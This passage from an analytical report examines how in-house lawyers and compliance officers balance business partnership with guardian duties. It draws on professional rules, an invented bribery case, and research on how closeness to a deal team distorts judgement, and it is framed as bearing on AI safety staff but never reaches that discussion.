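# The partner and guardian roles of in-house lawyers and compliance officers, and what they imply for AI safety staff

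## The two roles and how they collide

Large companies expect their in-house lawyers and compliance officers to help the business sign contracts, launch products and close acquisitions. They also expect them to keep the company within the law and its own standards, even when the managers who asked for help would rather not hear about those limits. Lawyers, regulators and scholars disagree about whether one person can do both jobs well. Companies that build AI models now face a similar question, because their safety staff, who assess and reduce the risks of those models, have to decide how closely to work with the product teams.

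The general counsel, also called the chief legal officer, heads a company's legal department. The chief compliance officer runs the programme that aims to prevent and detect breaches of law and company rules, through measures such as training, hotlines, checks on outside partners and internal investigations. A general counsel is a practising lawyer, and a court or professional body can discipline her for breaking the profession's rules. A chief compliance officer doesn't need a law licence, and in many companies works under the general counsel.

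In-house lawyers and compliance officers each have a partner role and a guardian role. The partner role means helping business leaders reach their commercial aims, as adviser, problem-solver or member of the executive team. The guardian role means protecting the organisation's legality and integrity, against its managers' wishes if necessary. A related term is "gatekeeper", which means someone who can prevent misconduct by withholding the approval or cooperation it needs. *Avoiding Gatekeeper Liability*, an article in the in-house lawyers' magazine ACC Docket, uses a broader definition that includes anyone with a professional obligation to spot and prevent misconduct. An auditor fits both definitions, because refusing to sign the accounts can stop a company from publishing them. A lawyer may fit only the broader one, if they are obliged to object to misconduct but the company can go ahead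 without their approval or cooperation.

### Who the client is

A company can act only through people, so its lawyer takes instructions from managers, but they are not her client. Under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which state courts adopt in their own versions, a company's lawyer represents the organisation itself. IADC's *Sample Joint Representation Language for Engagement Letter*, a training pack for defence lawyers, includes the rule and a script for interviewing employees. The lawyer begins by telling the employee that she represents the company and not him, and that only the company can decide to share with outsiders, including the government, what he tells her.

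Lawyers call this an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The general counsel of Upjohn, a drug maker, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to foreign officials to win government business. He and outside lawyers sent questionnaires to all the foreign managers and interviewed them. The Court held that attorney-client privilege protected the replies from the tax authorities, reasoning that employees well below the top often hold the facts a company's lawyers need.

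The distinction between a company and its managers usually makes no difference, because managers have the authority to decide for the company. Under the commentary to Missouri's version of the rule, the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Organization as Client* (1985), a lawyer must ordinarily accept a manager's decision even if its prudence is doubtful, and serious risk alone does not make a decision the lawyer's to make. The partner role rests on this principle, so a company lawyer who helps with a risky but lawful deal is doing her job.

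Once a lawyer *knows* that someone in the organisation is breaking the law, or a legal duty to the organisation, in a matter she is working on, and that substantial injury to the organisation is likely, she must act in the organisation's best interest. Unless she reasonably believes it unnecessary, she must refer the matter to higher authority and, if the case warrants it, to the highest authority, which the D.C. Bar describes as ordinarily the board of directors. If the board will not deal with a clear violation that is reasonably certain to do substantial harm, the model rule permits but does not require her to disclose what is necessary outside the company. The District of Columbia left that permission out of its own rule.

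Whether the duty applies depends largely on what the lawyer "knows". A lawyer can be taken to know what the circumstances make plain, but a strong suspicion does not trigger the duty, and a lawyer who stops asking questions early may never get beyond suspicion.

### Reporting up the ladder

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set a second standard for lawyers who advise listed companies. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to write conduct rules for these lawyers. The rules had to include what the SEC's summary describes as a duty to report evidence of violations "up-the-ladder" within the company. The SEC issued them in 2003 as Part 205.

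The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2020 reprint) requires a lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation by the company, or by any of its officers, directors, employees or agents, to report it at once to the chief legal officer, or to the chief legal officer and the chief executive together. The chief legal officer must look into it. She then either explains to the lawyer why there is no violation or takes all reasonable steps to make the company respond. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, he must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. He may go there directly if he reasonably believes that reporting to the two executives would be futile.

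Part 205 requires less certainty than Rule 1.13, since evidence of a violation is enough. It defines this as credible evidence on which it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer *not* to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. The law professors Cramton and Cohen call this a troublesome double negative. Read literally, the definition doesn't require a lawyer to report if careful lawyers could look at the same evidence and reasonably disagree about whether a violation is likely.

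The duty also has two gaps that matter for anyone who holds both roles. It covers only lawyers who are providing legal services, so, as ACC Docket points out, it does not apply to a lawyer acting for the company in a business capacity. The rule therefore covers less of a general counsel's work as she spends more of her time on business advice. Reports also go first to the general counsel, who may have to judge a report about a deal she helped to build. Enforcement does not appear to have made up for these gaps. Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, remarked in 2014 that lawyers were often missing from the gatekeeper cases she saw each week.

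Compliance chiefs who are not acting as lawyers have no duties under either set of rules, but they do have duties as company officers. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has long required directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee legal compliance and to act on red flags. In January 2023 a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster, extended that duty to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued its former global chief people officer, claiming that he ignored red flags about sexual harassment, and he argued that only directors owe a duty of oversight. Laster refused to dismiss the claim, but he did not find the officer liable. Micheletti (2023), in *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors*, describes the decision as the first of its kind. *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight*, a summary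 by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, explains that a department head's duty mainly covers that department, while a chief executive's or chief compliance officer's duty covers the whole company.

### How the job grew

In the usual account, large American companies in the mid-twentieth century took serious legal questions to a senior partner at an outside firm and left routine work to their own lawyers. From the late 1970s, companies began hiring experienced lawyers from those firms and doing more of the important work in-house, partly because outside fees were rising and regulation was growing. Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, calls this change an "inside counsel revolution". In a passage quoted in *The General Counsel Elevation Sensation* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2021), he writes that the general counsel has often replaced the law-firm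 partner as the chief adviser to the chief executive and the board.

Some general counsel then took on work outside law. Microsoft made Brad Smith its president as well as chief legal officer in 2015. Google put Kent Walker in charge of policy, trust and safety, and philanthropy in 2018, on top of legal affairs. At Spotify, Horacio Gutierrez ran the legal function, business development and user safety, so the same executive was responsible for new commercial partnerships and content moderation. Gutierrez's explanation was that the law gives technology companies little guidance on some of their biggest decisions, and that lawyers have had to learn to advise without that guidance.

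Most current figures come from organisations with an interest in the results. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (2026) covers 1,049 chief legal officers in 43 countries. The association is the professional body for in-house lawyers, and its partner on the survey, FTI Consulting, sells services to legal departments. In the survey, 74 per cent of respondents say they give proactive strategic advice. Morrison (2026), in *Chief Legal Officer / General Counsel Benchmarking*, reports that 64 per cent of chief legal officers also oversee compliance, 41 per cent ethics, 40 per cent privacy, 35 per cent risk and 13 per cent human resources.

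The survey also covers the reporting line, meaning the person or body that directs, appraises and can dismiss an officer. According to the Association of Corporate Counsel (2026), the share who report to the chief executive rose from 79 to 84 per cent in a year, while the share who report directly to the board fell from 7 per cent in 2024 to 1 per cent. Fifty-two per cent can still communicate directly with the board, though this is a weaker connection than reporting to it.

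KPMG (2026), subtitled "From gatekeeper to strategic leader", surveyed 468 general counsel and senior legal leaders between November 2025 and February 2026. KPMG sells legal services to in-house legal departments. Three-quarters of respondents said that colleagues regularly or constantly ask them to advise on non-legal matters. Fifty-three per cent said company leaders most value a balanced view of risk and opportunity in their commercial or strategic advice, and 29 per cent said attention to ethical implications. The 23 per cent who constantly advise on non-legal matters were happier in their jobs than the rest, and 74 per cent of them thought they were very likely to contribute to growth, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. KPMG did not compare how many problems the two groups found or how many deals they stopped.

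All of this is self-reported, and there is some reason to discount it. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 State of the Corporate Law Department Report* (2026), 86 per cent of general counsel call their department a significant contributor to the business, compared with 17 per cent of top executives. The surveys are good evidence that general counsel have wide business duties and see themselves as partners, but they provide little evidence of how much influence this gives them and almost none about the guardian role.

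### A deal with a doubtful agent

An invented case shows where the roles meet. A listed American maker of hospital scanners is close to winning a $60 million contract from a state hospital authority abroad. If the contract doesn't close by 30 June, the authority will reopen the bidding. In April the sales team hires a local agent recommended by someone in the health ministry. The agent wants 9 per cent of the price, or $5.4 million, paid into an account in a third country. One of the company's lawyers is embedded in the deal team, the group she is supposed to check.

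A large success fee, a recommendation from inside the ministry and an offshore account are familiar signs that part of the money may be going to an official, but they don't prove a bribe. Companies also use agents abroad for honest reasons, and some of those agents are expensive. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids American companies to pay foreign officials for business, either directly or through go-betweens.

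Guardian work has three parts. The first is to **detect** the problem, and the partner role helps with this. The lawyer sees the fee because she is drafting the agent's contract, and she learns about the ministry from a remark the sales manager makes on a call. A reviewer at headquarters would have received a form with neither fact on it. ACC Docket recommends close relations with business leaders because information then reaches the lawyer early.

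Six weeks later, the same closeness affects how she interprets what she sees. The sales manager explains that the agent banks abroad because of currency controls. That is plausible, and she needs it to be true for the deal to close in June. Without deciding to ignore a problem, she may gradually stop asking what the fee is for and start asking what wording would make it acceptable. If she accepts the plausible answer and looks no further, she does not "know" of a violation, and Rule 1.13 requires nothing more of her.

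Suppose she keeps going and asks who owns the agency. The reply doesn't name a shareholder who holds a one-third stake. The sales manager suggests signing now and finishing the checks later. She now has to **escalate**, which means taking the problem to someone with authority. Because she has a record of getting deals done, the general counsel takes her call, trusts her account of the facts and listens when she suggests selling without the agent.

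It also gives her something to lose, because if she goes over the sales manager's head, he may leave her off the next call, and she will then detect less on the next deal. The general counsel may already have told the chief executive that the contract is on track. Part 205 might not help, because a lawyer who only drafts an agency contract is arguably not practising before the SEC, and if she is, her first report goes to that same general counsel.

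In this version the general counsel does look into it, but by 24 June the agent has still not named the shareholder. Her remaining option is to **refuse** approval. Her refusal has force only if the company's procedures require the legal department's approval before anyone hires an agent. Otherwise, the chief executive can treat her objection as one more business risk. If the procedures do require approval, a general counsel known for finding ways to say yes is more likely to be believed when she says she can't find one, and she knows the deal well enough to ask the hospital authority for three more weeks.

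The partner role makes refusal harder mainly by giving her alternatives. She could add a strict anti-bribery promise to the agent's contract, postpone the first payment, or approve the agent subject to later checks. Some of these are sensible in some deals, but here each would let the contract close on 30 June with the central question unanswered. After closing, nobody on the team would have much reason to return to it.

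She refuses, and the chief executive objects. The audit committee backs her, but the hospital authority will not wait, so a competitor gets the contract. The company can calculate what it lost but not what it avoided, which will matter when the chief executive next reviews her performance.

In this report, erosion means a fall in a guardian's ability or willingness to detect, escalate or refuse that is caused by the partner role itself. A lawyer who misses the unnamed shareholder because she has forty other contracts to read has made an ordinary mistake, but if she stops asking because she wants the deal to close, that is erosion. The two can look identical from outside, which makes erosion hard to measure. A reviewer with no tie to the deal would have been safe from erosion, but might never have heard about the ministry.

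People who have thought about this problem take three main positions:

- The roles support each other, because managers bring problems early to an adviser they trust, and she can change a deal while it is still easy to change.
- Partnership distorts judgement, because an adviser who shares the team's aims comes to read both the facts and the law in the deal's favour, often without noticing.
- The guardian must be a separate office with its own line to the board, because a company cannot count on people to stop the business they are helping to win.

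## The case for one person holding both roles

Ben Heineman has made the fullest case that the partner and guardian roles support each other. He was General Electric's general counsel from 1987 to 2003, then its senior vice president for law and public affairs until he retired in 2005 (ACC Docket, *Interview with Ben Heineman*). He has since taught and written about the job, and his views carry weight in the profession. Foy (2016), who interviewed him for Canadian Lawyer, writes that if general counsel have a hero, it is Heineman.

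In *Caught in the Middle*, Heineman (2007) describes two ways a company lawyer can fail. A yes-person gets into the important meetings but goes along with what she should stop. A constant naysayer keeps her principles, but managers stop consulting her, so she has no effect on what they do. His example of a lawyer who did too little is Hewlett-Packard's general counsel in the affair of 2006, when people investigating boardroom leaks obtained directors' phone records under false pretences. Heineman writes that the general counsel came across the practice several times without probing whether it was legal. In the accounting scandals that began with Enron, some in-house lawyers also failed to ask hard questions, while executives left others out of key decisions. Heineman doesn't say whether the excluded lawyers had been naysayers.

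### Access, trust and refusal

A lawyer who works apart from the business tends to hear about a decision when managers have nearly made it. Bagley and Roellig's *The transformation of general counsel* describes how managers who see a lawyer mainly as a "cop" may leave her out of early discussions because they would rather apologise later than ask first. The later she joins, the more likely she is to have to say no. Managers who expect that answer may also slant the facts in the hope of a yes, which can leave her without the information she needs to judge when to refuse.

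A lawyer who is useful to the business gets into its discussions earlier. Heineman found that business leaders at General Electric valued lawyers who helped them get things done, and welcomed lawyers with that reputation into core business discussions if they also understood the company's technology, products and competitors. In *The GC's Greatest Challenge*, an excerpt from his 2016 book, he says the general counsel should have a standing invitation to strategy and budget reviews, executive committee meetings and the meetings that decide individual deals. There she can notice a problem early and suggest an alternative before anyone has made promises to a customer.

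Working together also builds trust, which makes a later refusal more credible. A manager who has watched a lawyer rescue ten difficult deals has some reason to believe her when she objects to the eleventh. In *The Inside Counsel Revolution*, Heineman (2016) says that "under appropriate conditions" an effective partner earns the trust and credibility she needs as a guardian.

Heineman told ACC Docket that being a good guardian also makes a lawyer a better partner. He explains this less fully, but a plausible reason is that a chief executive learns more from a lawyer's approval if he knows the lawyer would have objected to a bad plan. Guardian work also depends on the cooperation of business managers. In the 2010 essay *The General Counsel as Lawyer-Statesman*, Heineman asks lawyers to find each point where a legal requirement affects sales, finance or engineering and to build a control into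 the process there. Managers run those processes, so a lawyer they distrust will struggle to change them.

Heineman does not expect a guardian to refuse often. If managers propose dividing a market with a competitor, the guardian should tell them immediately that it is illegal. Most questions are less clear. For those, Heineman gave the decision maker several options that he considered lawful but that carried different legal, ethical and reputational risks, and he usually recommended one. He would limit the search for more facts to meet a real deadline, but not a "phony" one.

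This method leaves the lawyer to judge which options are lawful. In the hospital scanner case, she would have to make that judgement while wanting the deal to close.

### The lawyer-statesman

Heineman calls his ideal general counsel a "lawyer-statesman", who is a technical expert, a wise counsellor and a company leader. She first asks whether a plan is legal and then whether it is right. Heineman lists ten tasks for her, including building a strong legal department, helping with major transactions, creating channels for employees to report concerns, shaping the company's positions on public policy and managing crises. She also helps choose ethical standards stricter than the law, such as a ban on bribery in places where the law allows it. Such standards can cost money in the short term, so she has to persuade colleagues to judge them over years rather than by the next quarter.

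Her authority is narrower than this list suggests. Heineman's book describes her as one important voice of conscience among several executives who share power under the chief executive. In the 2010 essay, he writes that after giving her advice she should defer to the chief executive unless the action is unlawful. She can therefore detect and escalate many kinds of problem but refuse only a few. If a plan is reckless but lawful, she can argue against it, but the chief executive decides. She can also resign, and Heineman says she must be prepared to do so if the chief executive asks her to do or condone something clearly illegal or highly unethical, or shuts her out of major decisions.

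### What has to be in place

Heineman doesn't claim that every general counsel can hold both roles. He lists conditions, and many of them depend on other people.

The general counsel needs courage, tact, credibility and a job broad enough to cover ethics, reputation and public policy as well as law. Heineman adds that she needs a professional reputation outside the company, because it earns her respect inside. He also advises her to ally with the heads of finance, human resources, compliance and risk, who face the same tension between helping and checking the business. He concedes that these colleagues may instead serve the chief executive's whims.

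Lawyers placed inside business divisions need a duty to report their concerns upwards. The rule Heineman introduced at General Electric was much broader than Part 205, the SEC's reporting standard. It covered concerns as well as likely violations, and ethical and commercial risks as well as legal ones, and it applied to the company's lawyers worldwide. A division lawyer has a reason to keep quiet if the head of the division controls her career, so Heineman took a major role in deciding these lawyers' pay, shares and promotions.

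He also tried to keep escalation from ruining the lawyer's relationship with the business. The general counsel should listen and suggest actions without taking over the matter or going straight to the chief executive. If the chief executive needs to know, the division's lawyer and business leader should normally get a short time to tell him themselves. In the scanner case, that would have given the sales manager a chance to raise the missing shareholder before anyone went over his head.

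The chief executive must want a guardian and show it, first when hiring the general counsel and then by his behaviour in difficult meetings. The board must choose a chief executive who does. It should also oversee the hiring and any firing of the general counsel and have a large part in setting her pay, which should reward integrity and allow the company to recover money if she fails to show it. Heineman wants her to meet the board or one of its committees alone at least twice a year. He insists that the board schedule these meetings so that she can raise a problem without making a special request, which a chief executive could see as disloyalty.

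Candidates should also talk to directors and to outsiders who know the chief executive before accepting the job. Heineman notes that a general counsel cannot fire her chief executive the way a law firm can drop a bad client, so candidates should accept that they may have to leave, even if it costs them shares or deferred pay.

Many companies appear not to meet these conditions, since only about half of the chief legal officers in the Association of Corporate Counsel's survey can even communicate directly with the board.

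### What happened at General Electric

Heineman had unusual resources. He said in Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Rebel with a Cause* that the legal department had 1,300 lawyers in 100 countries when he left. He had filled senior posts with partners from leading law firms. When interviewing highly qualified candidates, he looked for people who could work well with business leaders but would still put the company ahead of their own division.

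The company also had several ways to find problems without relying on any one lawyer's friendships. In its compliance reviews, it first asked the most junior employees in distant offices for their concerns. The findings went up through each country and region to a review with the head of the global business, and internal audit staff checked the process. Employees could also report concerns through an ombuds system, a confidential channel outside the normal chain of command. They had a duty to speak up and could lose their jobs if they didn't.

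Division lawyers faced a similar penalty. Heineman regarded repeated failure to report serious concerns as grounds for dismissal. General Electric never had to fire anyone for it, but it did occasionally cut a lawyer's pay, mostly for lawyers he had inherited who were loyal to their business leader. By Heineman's own account, then, closeness to the business led some lawyers to withhold information even at a company he presents as a model, and he needed control over their pay to counter it.

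He also told Corporate Counsel Business Journal that he never had to say "You can't do this" to either of the chief executives he worked for, Jack Welch and Jeffrey Immelt. He said both men cared about integrity and wanted frank advice, so his job was to slow decisions down and bring in other perspectives. If he is right, early access made refusal unnecessary. But since he never flatly refused either man, his experience doesn't show whether a refusal would have stopped them.

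The rest of Heineman's evidence is mainly cases and endorsements. The Belfer Center's *The Inside Counsel Revolution*, a summary of the book, mentions examples from General Electric, Siemens, Enron, Google, Wal-Mart and dozens of other companies. He also cites a 2006 New York City Bar task force that called the general counsel central to effective corporate governance, and discloses that it interviewed him. These cases can show how a guardian fails or succeeds, but not whether general counsel who hold both roles stop more misconduct than those who keep their distance from the business.

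### Why an insider might be the best gatekeeper

Other writers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, argues that market power is what allows a lawyer to refuse a client's request. Clients once found it hard to judge legal work, so they stayed with a firm that knew them. Because changing firms was costly, an outside lawyer could more safely decline to help with, for example, a lawsuit that the client wanted to file purely for tactical advantage.

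The new general counsel removed that protection. Many had been partners in large firms, so they could work out what the company needed and choose a specialist for each job. If one firm refused, they could easily hire another.

Gilson then suggests that the power to refuse may have moved inside the company. Line managers still can't judge legal work well, and they now depend on the general counsel to diagnose problems and pick outside lawyers. A general counsel who believes a plan is unlawful can choose which firm to ask for an opinion and what to tell it. Gilson calls the inside lawyer his "best (and only)" candidate for the next private gatekeeper.

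Gilson has limited confidence in the idea. He expects companies to find ways to make their managers less dependent on the general counsel, and he worries that she may come to see other executives, rather than other lawyers, as her peers. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk asked him who would teach in-house lawyers to act as gatekeepers when outside firms were giving up the role. Gilson had no easy answer and shared Bebchuk's doubts.

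Bagley and Roellig want managers to learn enough law to take an active part in legal matters. That should help managers notice problems themselves, but if Gilson's theory is right, it also weakens the general counsel's influence over them.

Simmons and Dinnage (2011), in *Innkeepers*, put more weight on knowledge of the company. An in-house lawyer hears informal talk, knows who has influence and can often block a step by withholding sign-off. They imagine a conglomerate that has just bought a struggling chemicals maker. Its managers are busy cutting costs and raising output, so nobody is updating the compliance system, and an in-house lawyer is well placed to notice.

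They accept that such lawyers may be biased but reply that outsiders have biases too. Regulators and outside gatekeepers often rely on crude signals such as the share price and miss problems in daily operations. To strengthen the insider's independence, they suggest pay tied to compliance measures, shares that she must hold for a set period and better severance terms. They describe their claims about governance as aspirational because those claims apply only in favourable conditions.

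Bagley and Roellig cite rare statistical evidence from a 2011 study by Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor. The study examined share trading by company insiders during blackout windows, the periods before earnings announcements when companies restrict such trading. Insiders made fewer unusually profitable trades in these periods at companies that required the general counsel's approval. This suggests that general counsel don't simply approve whatever executives want. But the study compared companies that gave the general counsel a veto with companies that didn't. It therefore supports giving a guardian formal power to refuse, which a separate compliance officer could also hold.

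### How much depends on the chief executive

John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, doubts that anyone can trust a watchdog hired and paid by the party it watches. Heineman's own account lends this objection some support, since he writes that a general counsel's ability to hold both roles "turns on the CEO". This suggests that the arrangement works best under a CEO who supports it, though a company needs a guardian more when its CEO does not.

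Heineman tests his view on three imaginary companies:

- Company A has a good chief executive and a good board. The general counsel still needs courage, but she can hold both roles.
- Company B has a good board and a chief executive who leads poorly on integrity. She can report to the board, which can investigate. She will probably then leave on fair terms, and Heineman thinks it would be highly unusual for her to outlast the chief executive.
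- Company C has a bad chief executive and a bad board. She may have to resign. In some jurisdictions she can report certain illegal acts to regulators, but she can't reveal privileged information about conduct that is merely unethical.

She has a good chance of keeping both roles only in Company A. In Company B, she may succeed as a guardian once but lose her job for it, and the company then has to find another guardian.

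Heineman expects critics to say that he has defined the problem of independence away. He replies that he has identified the problem, and that if the outcome depends on conditions inside the company, reformers should work on those conditions. This answer is reasonable up to a point, because a board can set the general counsel's pay or meet her alone even if the chief executive objects. But a board willing to do this has probably also chosen a decent chief executive.

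Heineman's defenders could add that most chief executives are neither as good nor as bad as the ones in these examples. Heineman often describes a chief executive who is in a hurry, impatient with nuance and surrounded by colleagues who agree with him. Such a person may slow down for an adviser he trusts but not listen to a stranger who raises the same objection. Heineman's argument is strongest here, because the chief executive isn't set on breaking the law and the lawyer needs only time and attention.

 

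Defenders can also point out that a hostile chief executive is a problem for any guardian. The executive can deny a separate compliance office staff and information, and that office would have less goodwill to draw on when it objected. Heineman argues that regulators and outside gatekeepers can never prevent as much as good governance inside the company. This reply shows that separating the roles has drawbacks too, but not that they outweigh the drawbacks of combining them.

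Heineman is optimistic that more companies will meet his conditions. He told ACC Docket that "hard necessity" will bring this about, because regulation, lawsuits and public criticism make a strong general counsel valuable. Those pressures explain why companies want expert lawyers close to the business, but they don't guarantee that companies want lawyers who will say no, since an expert can also help them take more legal risk.

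The job may also demand too much of one person. Heineman admits that nobody, himself included, can handle its full scope alone, so he relies on delegation and strong colleagues. He described his own position to Corporate Counsel Business Journal as "one extreme", and he advises general counsel at smaller companies to pick the few most critical areas and argue for the best people there. That advice is sensible, but it leaves them without much of the structure that supported him.

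The theory is also hard to test. When a general counsel fails, a defender can usually argue that a condition was not met, for example because the chief executive was domineering or the board was passive. A fair test would compare companies that met the conditions in advance, some with a combined role and some with a separate guardian, but Heineman offers no such comparison.

Most of his safeguards protect a lawyer who knows something is wrong and fears the consequences of raising it. He lists group pressure and absorption into the company's culture among the obstacles, but his main remedy for them is strength of character. Courage and a private meeting with the board would do little to help the lawyer in the scanner case if she already believed the sales manager's explanation.

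## The case that partnership distorts judgement

The second position is about lawyers who never fully see that something is wrong, or who see it and find reasons to do nothing. In *The Banality of Fraud*, Kim (2005) contrasts two explanations for why in-house lawyers go along with managers' fraud. The "venality hypothesis" is that the lawyers are greedy or dishonest. Her own "banality hypothesis" is that most of them are ordinary people whose situation distorts their ethical judgement. She doesn't claim to know how common fraud is, but she does claim that blaming a few bad apples understates the problem.

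Kim illustrates this with Mark Belnick, the general counsel of Tyco, a conglomerate whose chief executive went to prison for stealing from it. Belnick had no independent access to the board. Prosecutors charged him too, but a jury acquitted him, which suggests that he was not simply corrupt.

### Obedience, alignment and conformity

Kim (2016), in *Inside Lawyers*, argues that an inside lawyer faces pressure to obey because she is an employee, to align herself with the managers she serves because she is their agent, and to conform because she is a member of a team.

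The pressure to obey comes partly from depending on one employer. An outside lawyer who offends a client usually has others, but an inside lawyer has only one, and it pays her salary. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's classic experiments on obedience, which began at Yale in 1961, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, about two-thirds continued to the maximum.

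A lawyer under this pressure may detect a problem but still fail to escalate it or refuse to take part. She has some reason for caution, because in a 2013 survey that Kim cites, 21 per cent of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. But going along can also end a career. More than twenty inside lawyers lost their jobs or rank amid allegations that they had gone along with backdating managers' stock options. Backdated options are worth more because they are falsely recorded as granted on a day when the company's shares were cheaper.

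Alignment affects a lawyer earlier, when she decides which questions to ask. A lawyer is supposed to adopt her client's aims. Her client is the company, but managers speak for it, so she can easily adopt their aims instead. Many lawyers also hold what Schaefer (2019), in *Behavioral Legal Ethics Lessons for Corporate Counsel*, calls a "zealous advocacy misconception", the belief that an adviser should champion any plan that is arguably lawful. That attitude suits a courtroom, where an opponent argues the other side and a judge decides, but nobody does either when a lawyer advises on a deal. In the hospital scanner case, alignment changes the lawyer's questions about the agent's fee.

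Conformity can affect all three parts of guardian work. If nobody else on a call seems worried about a 9 per cent fee, the lawyer may take their calm as evidence that the fee is normal. If she is worried, she may still hesitate to escalate, because that means accusing colleagues she will see again tomorrow, or to refuse, because she would be the person who lost the contract. Kim thinks no change in reporting lines can remove this pressure, because it comes with belonging to any group, and she doesn't exempt directors from it.

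Only some of this counts as erosion. A compliance officer who never helped with a deal can still fear for her job, so the pressure to obey comes mainly from employment. The partner role adds most to alignment and conformity, because it gives a lawyer the deal team's goals and makes her one of its members.

### Whether a lawyer should be the managers' friend

Lawrence Hamermesh, another law professor, replied to Kim in the essay *Who Let You into the House?* He objected mainly to her proposal that independent directors, not managers, should oversee the legal department. He predicted that managers would stop confiding in a general counsel they saw as a "cop", and asked whether someone facing fines or prison would rather talk to a policeman or to a close friend. Heineman makes the same argument about access, but Hamermesh's version concerns the managers with the most to hide.

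Kim answers that Hamermesh is worried about only one source of information. A general counsel can learn about misconduct from the people responsible or from others, either informally or through formal channels. A more independent general counsel might hear less from wrongdoers in informal talk, but managers who intend to commit fraud seldom consult their lawyers about it. At WorldCom, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, first learned of the accounting fraud from a manager in the wireless division, who told her that corporate accounting had taken $400 million from his reserve account to boost the company's income.

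A lawyer also can't offer a manager what a friend could. In her summary of *Inside Lawyers*, Kim points out that the lawyer cannot promise to keep a manager's secret, and that a court may require the lawyer to testify against the manager. The lawyer can properly promise only to listen carefully and not rush to judgement. Kim favours being friendly and trying to talk managers out of bad plans, but she notes that a manager desperate enough to consider wrongdoing may not be open to persuasion.

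Kim's reply works best against deliberate fraud. Her scheme separates perpetrators from everyone else, which is less useful for the many problems that start before anyone has decided to do wrong. The sales manager in the scanner case may think he is passing on good news when he mentions the ministry, and he might not mention it in front of someone he saw as a monitor. Neither side has data on how often such remarks matter. Kim accepts that some loss of information is plausible but doubts it would outweigh a greater willingness to intervene.

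She argues that inside lawyers fail mostly because they are unwilling to act, not because they lack information. Her example is General Motors, where a defective ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags while a car was moving. Since 2003, a written policy had required the company's lawyers to bring serious unresolved problems to the general counsel. By 2010 they knew of fatal crashes in which airbags had not opened, but none of them told the general counsel about a possible recall until December 2013.

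Her own account of the case complicates this. A police report linking the switch to an airbag failure entered the legal department's files in 2007, but none of the lawyers or engineers working on the car reported being aware of it until 2014. Many lawyers handled cases involving the switch or the airbags without connecting the two problems. The company therefore failed to detect the connection and also lacked the will to act. These failures may be related, since people who don't want to act on an answer have less reason to look for it.

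### How a risk comes to seem normal

In-house lawyers sometimes say they have "got comfortable" with a deal, meaning they have satisfied themselves that it is lawful and legitimate. In *Getting (Too) Comfortable* (2012), Donald Langevoort, a Georgetown law professor who once worked at the SEC, asks how in-house lawyers at financial firms might have become comfortable with the risks behind the financial crisis. He points to a combination of unclear information, change too slow to notice, and people's habit of concluding what they would like to be true.

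Suppose a bank's lawyer reviews bonds backed by home loans. Each year the lenders check borrowers' incomes a little less carefully, and she compares the new bonds with last year's, which caused no trouble. No single year's change looks alarming, but she would have rejected the latest bonds if she had seen them five years earlier.

Langevoort also argues that highly competitive financial firms promote people whose way of thinking suits the business, and he expects this to apply to lawyers too. A lawyer who keeps raising remote dangers may be passed over for one who is comfortable with risk. By the time the latter becomes general counsel, nobody needs to pressure her, because she already sees things as the traders do. If Langevoort is right, some of Heineman's advice could backfire, because a firm that looks for lawyers who work well with business leaders may also select for comfort with risk.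 Langevoort's article ends with an agenda for research, and his account of the crisis is best read as a hypothesis.

In *Gatekeepers, Cultural Captives, or Knaves?*, Langevoort (2019) later looked more closely at how awareness develops, describing it as a continuum. At first a person may not see an ethical question. When warning signs appear, she plays them down, partly because people are slow to understand what they would rather not know. With further evidence she becomes somewhat aware of the problem but makes excuses. By the time she sees the situation clearly, she may be so involved that she helps to hide it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" in a similar account of auditors, who often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

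Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer's duty to escalate starts when she "knows" of a violation. If she comes to know only at the end of this sequence, the duty starts when she has most to lose by acting on it.

Langevoort worries that this account is too kind. Steven Vaughan and Emma Oakley interviewed lawyers at elite London firms and found them openly uninterested in ethics beyond staying within the law. Another study described sales managers who falsified performance reports and admitted they knew it was wrong. Blind spots also do not easily explain the conduct of Timothy Muir, the lawyer in Schaefer's main example. Muir helped a payday lender pretend that Native American tribes owned the business so that it could avoid state limits on interest. The company told staff in Kansas to lie about where they worked and gave them weather reports for the tribes' locations in case a customer made small talk.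 A court sentenced Muir to seven years in prison.

Langevoort assumes that self-deception and conscious wrongdoing are both common, but says no method establishes how common each is. Laboratory experiments are poor at separating them, and convicted executives may misremember their motives or prefer a flattering account of them.

### Experiments on judging after taking a side

Experiments can test the narrower claim that taking one side of a question biases a person's later attempt to judge it impartially. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and seller each stated publicly what they thought it was worth. Their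 agents then endorsed those figures or suggested changes, and advised what price to offer or accept.

The experimenters also asked each agent for a valuation that the buyer and seller never saw, and told agents to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent who came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. Agents therefore had good reason to set their role aside if they could.

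The agents' roles affected their private valuations of the company, which averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. The agents knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figures by about $0.13 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

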